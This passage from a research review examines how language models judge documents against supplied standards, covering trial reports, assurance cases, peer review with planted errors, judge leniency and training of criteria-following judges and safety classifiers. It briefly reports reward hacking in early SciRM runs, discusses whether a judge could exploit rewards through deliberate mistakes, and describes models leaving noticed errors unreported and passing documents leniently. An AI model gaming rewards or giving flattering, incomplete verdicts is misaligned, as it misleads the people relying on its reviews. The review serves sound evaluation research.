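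The models disagreed most about why the trial ended. The scoring rules gave zero to any point that didn't apply, so a model that followed them strictly would mark down a trial for finishing normally, while one that used common sense would not. The models also differed widely on whether the treatments looked alike, which matters mainly in trials where patients don't know which treatment they are getting. Tsybulnik and colleagues suggest that the models differ mostly in how strict they are about partial answers. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit differences in how the models handle points that don't apply. No person rated these 20 trials, so we can't tell from the study which model was most accurate.

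People also find some of these points hard. In an earlier study that Tsybulnik and colleagues cite, two trained reviewers had an agreement (kappa) of only 0.53 when judging whether a report explained how staff were kept from knowing the next patient's treatment.

### "Reported" and "adequately reported"

CONSORT asks how the researchers produced the random order of treatments. Three reports might answer like this:

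- "Patients were randomly assigned."
- "A computer program generated the order of treatments."
- "Patients who arrived on even dates received the drug."

The first sentence mentions randomisation but gives no method. The second gives a method. The third also gives one, but it is flawed because staff could predict the next patient's treatment and choose whom to admit that day. A model that only checks for a mention of randomisation would pass all three. A model that checks whether the report gives enough detail would fail the first, and only a model that judges the trial itself would fail the third.

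Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether information was present, not whether it was accurate or good, so their 57% does not mean that 57% of trial methods were sound. Tsybulnik and colleagues also judged completeness, giving half a point for incomplete detail. Their three models agreed almost perfectly on whether a report gave its scientific background but poorly on points that needed more judgment.

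Models can also confuse requirements that have similar wording. CONSORT-AI adds 11 points to the CONSORT checklist for trials of AI tools. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 41 such trials. The best, a version of GPT-4, matched published human ratings on 86.5% of points. But the six models averaged 48.8%, about what a coin toss would give, on one point. That point requires a trial to state which input data it accepted, such as which scans were clear enough to use. Nearly every trial states which *patients* it accepted, but that is a different requirement. Luo and colleagues also rated the trials themselves, and their ratings agreed with the published ones with a kappa of 0.65.

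### Safety arguments

Engineers who build systems such as medical pumps and self-driving cars often write an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They divide a main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. A reviewer has to check both that the case covers the right topics and that the evidence supports the claims.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases against four criteria, such as whether the argument was well formed and whether it stood up to criticism. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. All four models are now far behind the best models available.

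Average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75 on a five-point scale, but scores for how far the models agreed case by case ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance. These scores are very uncertain because there were only four cases and the ratings were bunched in the middle of the scale, but they do show that models with similar average ratings can disagree about individual cases.

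Companies keep expert reviews of real assurance cases private, so the study had no answer key, and one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful the models' reviews were. Reviews became much more informative when the prompt asked the model to list each issue, describe it and suggest a correction. In the case for a painkiller pump, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence under it. The format makes this kind of omission easier to see, since every claim should have something attached. All four models sometimes referred to parts of the argument that didn't exist, and some failed to list every duplicated label when asked to, a task that a very short program could do. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to correct the reviews.

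### Peer review

Peer reviewers judge research papers against a looser standard, and they miss errors. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into reports of medical trials, and human reviewers found an average of three.

Models can miss most of the errors in a document they review. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and left the contradicting evidence in place. For example, an abstract might give a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25. When asked for an ordinary review, two models found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% after Alharbi added a one-sentence instruction to check the abstract against the results and the claims against the figures.

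The models' scores were no use for choosing between papers. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. The models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average score between 7.0 and 7.2. Half of the reviews the models wrote without access to the figures still described them.

These errors were contradictions within the text, so the known difficulty with omissions cannot explain the low rates. The choice of models can partly explain them, because Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Pixtral Large were both well behind the best models by August 2026.

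Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) designed *ProReviewer* to make a small model investigate a paper as a careful reader would. The model reads one section at a time and logs the paper's claims, open questions and findings. It can mark a claim as supported or weak when it reaches the evidence, and every criticism in the final review has to cite a log entry. On 115 papers with one planted logical error each, ProReviewer found 27% of the errors. The best alternative, which used a model about fifty times larger, found 21%, or about seven fewer errors.

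Two people checked 120 of ProReviewer's review points. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Most of the faults therefore came from misreading the paper, for instance taking a number from the wrong row of a table, rather than from drawing conclusions from the log. Citations to the log are useful mainly for helping an editor find where to check.

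### Newer models on planted errors

Stronger models find far more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60, and the weakest system, a commercial review service, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

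In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. Their own system, SKEPTHICAL, runs calculations to check numbers and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims. It found 70.6% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers. In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most, 81.1%.

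Detailed instructions helped some models more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when asked in one sentence for a referee's report, and 37.3% when given 978 lines of instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed, going from 60.5% to 61.3%. Alharbi's low first figure may therefore partly reflect what the models did unprompted rather than what they could do.

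Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review clean copies of the papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in that study and found 71 errors, but the other 441 or so comments could be sound criticisms, mistakes or a mixture. Combining several systems would find more errors but also produce more of these other comments.

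There is little evidence on how well models find errors that nobody planted. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with people on published papers about microbes and cancer. Of the 13 contradictions people had identified, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one, though they also found some that the human reader had missed. Even so, the models' ratings of each paper's reliability did not differ significantly from the experts'.

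### Noticing an error without reporting it

A model may notice an error but not mention it in its review. When Fang and colleagues examined ProReviewer's failures, they found errors that it had recorded in its log but left out of the final review.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) gives stronger evidence from simulated court cases. Eight newer models acted as judges and received a lawyer's arguments containing a planted legal error. The error reached only 2.9% of the 3,832 rulings, but under an ordinary prompt the judges named and corrected it 9% of the time. When the prompt said they had a duty to check, the rate rose to 25% overall and from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5, though two models didn't improve. The judges may have avoided the error by recalling the real case, so a correct ruling doesn't prove that they checked the lawyer's argument. A silent correction is also of little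 help in a review, because the author never learns that the document is wrong.

### Where the results conflict

Models do best when someone has already done part of the check. AIReg-Bench supplies the right article and a short excerpt, and the CONSORT studies supply a list of points to check. GB/T-Bench also lists the types of error to look for, but the model has to search a long document, compare distant sections and classify each defect exactly. These extra demands probably matter more than the subject of the documents. A model from 2023 could answer most CONSORT questions correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly half the errors in GB/T-Bench's Chinese standards.

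The findings on omissions also seem to conflict, but the tasks were different. Every system in Litvak's study missed the same seven omissions when it had to identify missing information without a list of questions. GPT-4o mini, which had a question about each point, caught most of the unreported points in trial reports. However, using the list also led it to often report information as missing when it was there.

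Models also differ in how readily they pass documents. Alharbi's two models praised papers that people had rejected, and GPT-4o was the most generous of the three CONSORT judges and the third most lenient of the ten on the AI Act. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly harsher than the legal experts. A journal or regulator that replaces one model with another could therefore change its pass rate without changing its standard, and would need to test the new model on a set of documents with known verdicts before relying on it.

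## Why training may incline models to describe, and the evidence against

One possible reason models miss omissions and ignore rules is that training gives them a lot of practice at describing texts and little at judging them. Next-word prediction, question-answering exercises, preference training and the way developers collect labels could each have this effect. The arguments about the first three are conjectures based on how training works. The argument about labels rests on measurements, though these come from models much simpler than a chatbot.

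### Three conjectures about training

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what usually comes next. After a lease clause about a landlord's notice, that is usually another clause or, in a commentary, a paraphrase. Where the text contains a verdict on the clause, the model can often predict it from what is normal for such leases, without applying the housing code. But training text also includes court judgments, audit reports and marked essays, and predicting the last line of a judgment may require applying the law to the facts. Whether next-word prediction favours description therefore depends on the mix of texts and on how often the model can predict verdicts equally well without applying the relevant rule.

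Question-answering exercises may add to the effect. In many of them, the right answer is a phrase from a passage given to the model. A model trained on thousands of these may look for something to report even when the passage has no answer. For example, when asked how many customers an outage affected, it may give the nearest number in the passage. Some exercises do include unanswerable questions and reward the model for saying that the passage has no answer, which is the response needed when checking for omissions. Models could also miss omissions for reasons unrelated to the exercises. Fu and colleagues, for example, suspect the attention mechanism.

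The conjecture about preference training is that people like to hear that their document is fine, so models learn to say so. Shapira and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of this kind of training:

*π*\*(*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

Here *π*₀(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* before training, *π*\*(*x*) is its probability afterwards, *r*(*x*) is its reward, and *β* controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Suppose that before training, a model gives "complies" and "fails" a probability of 0.5 each for a borderline lease. If the reward for "complies" is higher by 1 and *β* is 0.5, the odds become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the probability of "complies" rises to 88%. A modest preference among raters can therefore become a strong lean in the model. The conjecture is that raters prefer lenient verdicts, but if they rewarded harsh reviews, the same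 training would make the model harsh.

### Labelling features and labelling violations

Many models learn from labels that people attach to examples. A developer who wants a model to detect rule-breaking can ask people whether each example breaks the rule, or ask them which features they see and then apply the rule to their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two methods give the same result. They strongly suspect that asking about features is standard practice, but few developers disclose how they collect labels.

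The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. The pet code, for instance, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Each code came with 2,000 photographs or comments. For every item, 20 people who had not been told the rule said which features they saw, and 20 others read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The researchers then counted each answer from the first group as a violation if it included at least one of the features.

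The feature labels produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, rising to 63.3% among meals whose features people disagreed about.

Some of the gap could come from combining three answers. If a labeller has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reporting each of the three features, an item with none of them still counts as a violation about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). But the people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so combining answers can't be the whole explanation. Telling the feature labellers about the setting, such as an office or school, did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues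 suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm somebody, but they did not test this directly.

They then trained small image and text classifiers on each set of labels and compared the results with people's direct judgments. Under every code, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

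This comparison treats people's direct judgments as correct, but they may not be. If a building excludes large dogs, someone who lets a Labrador through may be making a mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before reaching a verdict or reach a verdict and then justify it. The classifiers also learnt one fixed code from its labels, without receiving the rule as an input, while an LLM judge has to apply whichever standard is in the prompt.

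### Asking for opinions or supplying guidelines

Labels also depend on whose standard the labellers use. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish "descriptive" labelling, which records what each person believes, from "prescriptive" labelling, in which everyone is asked to apply one written view. They randomly split 60 people into three equal groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

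| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people, as Cohen's kappa does for two. People given the short definition agreed no more than people asked for their personal opinions, and Röttger and colleagues think that those with little guidance fell back on their own views. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels were right, because 20 people can misread a guideline in the same way. But without high agreement, the labels don't give a model a single standard to learn.

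In preference training, people often choose which of two answers they prefer, which is closer to giving an opinion than to following guidelines. This may teach a model what people approve of but give it little practice at applying a written policy. This is also a conjecture, since Röttger and colleagues did not train any models.

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both of Röttger's methods are descriptive, as they use the term, because both have people judge whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a platform's rules. The objection is only partly convincing, because people who compare a post with detailed written criteria are already applying a standard, even if no one calls the result a violation. However, the experiment with the four codes suggests that the word "violation" could make them more cautious.

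### Lenient judges

Many LLM judges report too few violations, though they should report too many if feature labels were the main influence on them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback that other models wrote on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the highest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

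Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones is correct about 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting every comment. A majority vote among the 14 models caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever four models rejected it raised this to 30.9%.

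Newer judges have a similar bias on a different task. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 records of AI agents trying to complete tasks on computers and phones. People determined whether each attempt had succeeded, and 27 models judged the same records. The models wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes, and the ratio was about two to one among the strongest judges. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was fairly balanced, accepting 91.1% of the successes and rejecting 88.9% of the failures.

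Sun and colleagues think the judges relied too much on the agents' own accounts. Removing the written record of each agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while using a different selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A judge that accepts "task completed" because the agent wrote it is repeating the claim instead of checking it, as the conjectures about training predict. But the written record also contains good evidence, and accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it. Removing the reasoning but keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. A better test of whether judges repeat agents' claims would change only the agent's closing claim.

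*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an older study, also connects leniency with omissions. Models graded answers to trivia questions against an answer key. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of incomplete answers. When not following the answer key, GPT-4 Turbo would answer "correct" an estimated 69% of the time and Llama 3 70B 90%, compared with 50% for a neutral judge. The estimate for JudgeLM 7B, a small model built for judging, was 19%.

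### Strict judges

Other studies found large differences in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. The average marks of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. All 12 models' marks still correlated with human marks to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation measures how similarly two markers rank essays, regardless of how generous each one is. Switching to another version of the same model changed the average mark by up to 133 points.

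Some automated essay markers are also stricter than people, according to earlier research cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). One reason may be that they penalise small errors that people overlook.

Strictness can also depend on the question. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine models a ten-question survey about the hatefulness of social media comments and compared their answers with people's. They placed each question on a scale by how hateful a comment had to be before raters answered yes. Relative to the other questions, the models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than people did, but called comments dehumanising less readily.

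No single tendency towards leniency explains all these results. Preference training could make a model lenient about an agent's work and strict about offensive comments if raters rewarded both, but this would have to be tested.

### Prohibited features and required features

The harshness of models trained on feature labels and the leniency of LLM judges may both come from seeing features too readily. This habit could make a checker harsh about prohibitions and lenient about requirements. Nearly all the features in Balagopalan's codes were things that should not be there, so a labeller who saw a feature too readily created a violation. A reporting standard usually requires something to be present, so a checker who too readily sees "an action that will prevent a recurrence" in the hosting company's report will pass it.

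The benefit-of-the-doubt explanation predicts the opposite for requirements. People who know that a verdict depends on their answer would be more willing to accept a vague promise as an action, so the feature labels would again be harsher. Repeating the experiment with documents that must contain certain items would show which prediction is right. The meal policy included only one feature of this kind, less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables, which isn't enough to settle the matter.

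### Post-training and approved behaviour

Some evidence counts against the idea that training inclines models to describe. Shapira and colleagues compared 10,050 human decisions in games with the probabilities that 120 pairs of base and post-trained models gave to moves such as "accept" and "reject". In games with several rounds, the base models usually predicted people's decisions better than their post-trained counterparts did.

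The result reversed in simpler situations. The post-trained model predicted people better in 57 of 71 pairs for single-round games and in 62 of 90 for choices between lotteries. Even within bargaining games, post-trained models predicted better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, while base models predicted better in later rounds, by 82 to 4. Post-training therefore didn't simply damage the models' ability to predict people.

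Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moved the models towards behaviour that people approve of. This helps the models predict people who behave as theory recommends, but not once those people start to bluff and retaliate. In single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28 for base models. However, such games are common in textbooks, so post-training may have reinforced textbook answers more than a general sense of what people ought to do.

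The study is evidence against the claim that post-training makes models more descriptive in general. But predicting a bargainer's next move is different from reporting what a lease contains, and a model could get worse at the first without getting worse at the second.

### "Who is likely" and "who should"

The paired questions that Bhargava and colleagues asked about equally qualified people test more directly whether models can tell a descriptive question from a normative one. The 697 scenarios covered hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation, and the two people in each differed in characteristics such as race, gender or class. Six models answered both questions. The researchers calculated

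*separation* = *E*(should) − *E*(likely)

where *E* is the share of scenarios in which the model treated the two people equally. A model that predicts discrimination but recommends equal treatment scores close to 1, and a model that gives the same answers to both questions scores 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 on average. It treated the two people equally in 79% of its recommendations, and its score implies that it did so in about 24% of its predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. Where the two people differed in race, GPT-5.5 predicted a better outcome for one of them in only 2% of scenarios, but favored one of them in 17% of its recommendations. If training made models describe when they should judge, we would expect them to recommend whatever usually happens. GPT-5.5 mostly made the opposite mistake, giving an even-handed answer when asked what was likely.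 However, declining to predict discrimination may sometimes be sensible caution.

The scores depend heavily on the prompt. In some scenarios, the question about what should happen also told the model to pick one person. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.02. When models had to pick one person, all six favoured whoever came first in the prompt. Removing words such as "should" and "likely" from a simplified prompt changed a model's average by up to 0.46. The scores are therefore better for comparing models under one prompt than for measuring how well a model understands the distinction.

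All six models learnt to predict text, yet their scores vary widely, so next-word prediction alone doesn't determine whether a model distinguishes describing a text from judging whether it meets a standard.

### Components that carry evaluations

Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts that produce its evaluations. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with up to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They focused on attention heads, which bring information from earlier words into the processing of later ones.

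They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and greeting or avoiding the host of a party. They then copied one head's output from the better version into the model's processing of the worse version and measured how far the model's evaluation moved. In each model, they picked ten heads that mattered for moral examples, and these mattered just as much for etiquette, prudence, taste and the use of evidence. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

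Instruction tuning hardly changed the division of work among the heads. The pattern in each base model correlated with the pattern in its tuned version at 0.87 to 0.97. Pretraining therefore seems to produce most of this machinery. A model that learns only to continue text also learns to evaluate what the text describes, which counts against a strong form of the conjecture about next-word prediction.

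However, the heads may deal with what is good or bad for people in general, rather than with norms specifically. When the word "morally" was left out, they accounted for the same share of the effect on phrases in which something good or bad simply happens to a person. The largest models in the study are also small by current standards.

### Absorbed norms and supplied standards

In these last three experiments, the models had no written standard to apply, so they relied on norms they had absorbed in training, such as that mocking a child is wrong or that equal candidates deserve equal treatment. Kierans and colleagues distinguish between values and norms, and that distinction applies here, so the findings don't conflict with the evidence that models sometimes ignore the rule in the prompt.

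Absorbed norms may even explain some of those failures, as when a model judges a lease unacceptable based on a general impression of what landlords should do. The model is making a normative judgment but using the wrong standard, and more training in normative judgment could make this worse if the examples always agreed with common sense. The verdict would also depend on which norms the model had absorbed. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that open-source models rated social situations as more wrong than people did, while Claude rated them as less wrong.

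Models can also apply a rule they are given. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), their judgments about violations depended on both the wording of a rule and its purpose, even when the researchers changed the instructions and the answer scale. Wording and purpose can conflict. A landlord who enters without notice to stop a burst pipe breaks the wording of a lease's 24-hour notice rule but arguably not its purpose. The study's results make it hard to argue that training leaves models able only to describe. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that models can apply a supplied rule, but don't do so reliably when a norm absorbed in training or the text's own claims offer an easier answer.

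### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate the proposed causes by training several copies of one base model, changing one ingredient at a time and keeping the amount of training the same.

| Proposed cause | What differs between copies | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | How much of the text shows people applying written rules | Copies with more of this text follow a changed rule more often |
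| Question-answering exercises | Whether some questions have no answer in the passage | Copies without such questions miss more omissions |
| Preference training | Whether raters reward favourable verdicts or correct ones | Copies rewarded for favourable verdicts pass more documents, sound and defective |
| Labels | Whether people list features or apply the rule | Copies give different verdicts on the same documents |

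Every copy would judge the same documents, some sound, some with an omission and some with a false statement. For the changed-rule test, each document would come with two versions of the standard that require opposite verdicts. The standards should include both prohibitions and requirements, because the effect of feature labels may differ between them. Researchers should also ask descriptive questions about the same passages to distinguish a misreading from a failure to apply the rule.

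Researchers would need to measure how many documents each copy of the model passes and, separately, how well it ranks sound documents above defective ones. If preference training only makes a model more agreeable, the trained copy should pass more documents but rank them about as well as before. A base model may not answer a question about compliance, but researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to "complies" and "fails", as Shapira and colleagues did with moves in games.

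An easier first step would be to run the changed-rule test on existing pairs of base and post-trained models. If both models in a pair ignored the new rule equally often, post-training would be an unlikely cause. If only the post-trained model ignored it, researchers would still need the separate copies to find out which part of post-training caused this.

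## Training judges to use criteria given in the prompt

If a model judges every lease by the same housing code during training, it can learn which leases fail without reading the code. Developers can remove this shortcut by putting the code in the model's input and changing it between examples. If the lease with twelve hours' notice appears once with a code that requires 24 hours and once with a code that requires ten, as in the changed-rule test, a model that uses only the lease gets exactly one of the two verdicts right.

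The training set also needs leases that pass the 24-hour code and leases that fail the ten-hour code. Otherwise the model could learn to answer "fails" whenever it sees a 24-hour code and ignore the lease. If passes and failures are balanced for each lease and for each code, a model that uses only the lease or only the code does no better than guessing, so it has to compare the two.

### SciRM, a judge of academic writing

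Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained a small judge called SciRM in roughly this way. It starts from Qwen2.5 7B, and each input has three parts:

- **Query:** the task and the text to judge, such as a comment from a peer review.
- **Criteria:** what to assess, and what each score means.
- **Examples:** a sample evaluation for each possible score.

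The model writes its reasoning and then a score. The 58,712 training examples cover eight criteria. Three concern a paper's discussion of earlier research, and five concern qualities of review comments, such as how actionable a comment is or how clearly it identifies the passage it criticises. A comment can point to an exact passage without suggesting anything the authors could do about it, so the right score depends on the criterion as well as the comment.

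SciRM learns by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the first of two training stages, the rewards are:

| What the model gives as its score | Reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the required place | −0.5 |
| Something other than a number | 0 |
| A number that isn't on the scale | 0.25 |
| A wrong score that is on the scale | 0.5 |
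| The right score | 1.5 |

In one example, a reviewer complains that a paper tests its method only on tasks with short outputs, a slightly limited setting for its claims. The right score for actionability is 1 out of 5, meaning the authors would not know what to do after reading the comment. To score a 3, the comment would have to state an action, even if vaguely. The original Qwen model gave it a 3, reasoning that the authors could infer that they needed more varied datasets. SciRM gave it a 1 because the comment names a limitation without proposing a change.

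Under the first-stage rewards, the 1 would get 1.5 and the 3 would get 0.5. A 2 would also get 0.5, because the reward doesn't depend on how far off a wrong score is. Suppose that of four sampled answers, one gives a 1, two give a 3, and one gives no score. Their average reward is 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the 1, discourages the answer without a score, and does neither to the 3s.

In early runs, some answers earned rewards by discussing only the scoring criteria, and others ran on until they hit the length limit. Şahinuç and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from answers that are very short or very long. For long answers, it is

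*penalty* = ((*L* − (1 − *k*)*T*) / (*kT*))²

where *L* is the answer's length in tokens (words or word fragments), *T* is the maximum length, and *k* sets where the penalty begins. If *T* is 1,000 and *k* is 0.2, the penalty starts above 800 tokens, reaches 0.25 at 900, and reaches 1 at 1,000. A correct answer of 900 tokens would earn 1.25.

None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning supports the score. Other methods do reward intermediate reasoning, both in invented worlds governed by rules and in legal cases.

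### Whether the second stage rewards deliberate mistakes

The second stage trains the model to reconsider its answers. The researchers collect the model's reasoning and scores on the training examples. They then delete each score, keep the reasoning, and add an instruction to revisit the query and criteria before giving a final score.

| First score | Reward if the final score is right | Reward if the final score is wrong |
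|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | −0.5 |

In the review example, changing a 3 to a 1 earns 1.0, and changing a 1 to a 3 costs 1.0.

The reward for correcting a mistake is twice the reward for being right both times. The model cannot exploit this by making a mistake on purpose, because its first answer is already fixed when the second stage begins. It could if it wrote both answers in one attempt and the reward reinforced both.

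The bonus for correcting mistakes also has less effect than it appears to. A right final score earns 1.5 more than a wrong one whether the first score was right (0.5 against −1.0) or wrong (1.0 against −0.5). GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, which all follow the same stored reasoning, and subtracts their average reward, so only this difference matters. A reward of 1.5 for any right final score and 0 for a wrong one should therefore train the model in the same way. The second stage may still help by giving the model practice at rereading the criteria.

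### Results on familiar and unfamiliar criteria

The table gives accuracy, where 1 is perfect. SciRM trained on the first two tasks but not on the last two.

| Model | Earlier research | Review comments | Novelty | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
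| SciRM, first stage only | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| SciRM, both stages | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On the familiar tasks, SciRM matched GPT-5.2 on one and clearly beat it on the other. The second stage didn't help with either.

The results on unfamiliar tasks are weaker. In the novelty task, the judge reads two assessments of a paper and decides whether they agree about its novelty. Şahinuç and colleagues credit the second stage with the rise from 0.61 to 0.74. But the test has only 76 pairs, and the assessments agree in 56 of them, so a program that always answered "agree" would also score 0.74. In the revision task, the judge decides whether an edit followed an instruction and improved a paragraph. SciRM did better on this task than the original Qwen2.5 model but worse than Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size and had no training of this kind.

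The researchers also trained a version without two of the criteria for review comments, then tested it on those two. It judged actionability better than every outside model (the best, o3-mini, scored 0.49), but not as well as the versions trained on that criterion. Qwen3, o3-mini and GPT-5.2 were better than it at judging how clearly a comment identifies what it criticises. Training on some criteria therefore helps somewhat with others, at least when the comments come from the same collection. The criteria used to train this version included helpfulness, which probably overlaps with actionability.

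### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Online platforms and chatbot developers use classifiers to check messages against a content policy. Llama Guard uses fixed categories, but newer classifiers take the policy as an input, so an operator can edit the rules without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two gpt-oss-safeguard models that take a policy and a message together and return a label with their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the example of a video game forum looking for posts about cheating. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's own test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can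 still do better on complex tasks.

To train such a model, developers need examples whose labels depend on the policy, and they have found several ways to get them. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn each rule into a yes-or-no question. A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it breaks one rule but not a similar one, and writes a question about each. One such text encourages somebody to set a building on fire while people are asleep inside. The right answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a related category that the text avoids. The training data includes about 4.4 million examples of this kind, out of 54.1 million. Shieldstral, a model with three billion parameters, then calculates

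*score* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

and flags the text if the score is above 0.5.

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) widen or narrow a rule, add an exemption, or change what evidence it requires, then relabel the same content under the edited rule. This can turn a violation into acceptable content, or the reverse. They also shorten, merge, reword and rename the rules so that the model can't rely on a rule's title or its place in the list.

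SingGuard's reasoning mode gives a quick verdict, checks the rules one by one, and then gives a final answer. In reinforcement learning, the safe-or-unsafe verdict in that final answer counts for 80% of the reward, and naming the right rule counts for 20%. Bai and colleagues were concerned that the reasoning would merely justify the quick verdict. They therefore applied the reinforcement learning update only to the reasoning and the final answer, leaving out the first token, which contains the quick verdict.

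Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, take pairs of policies and verdicts from a dataset about keeping chatbots to permitted topics in areas such as healthcare and finance. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, use "Contradictory Example Training" to make a model interpret policies instead of memorising them. They report that their nine-billion-parameter model is at least as accurate across seven kinds of harm as leading models about a hundred times larger.

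### The case for training on one policy

Reading the policy every time takes computing power, and Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAM* that it is often unnecessary because most organisations enforce a few policies that seldom change. Their method instead uses the policy to create training data. Language models write questions that users might ask, then answers that follow or break each rule. A panel of models scores every answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and a small model learns to predict the scores for all 17 rules at once.

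On four sets of answers that people had rated, PAM's agreement with the raters averaged 0.624, compared with 0.630 among the raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect. It also ran 5 to 100 times faster than models that are given the policy. However, PAM cannot pass the changed-rule test, because its input does not include the rule. If the hosting company tightened its policy on outage reports, PAM would keep applying the old version until somebody generated new data and retrained it. For a policy that changes once a year, the speed may be worth the retraining.

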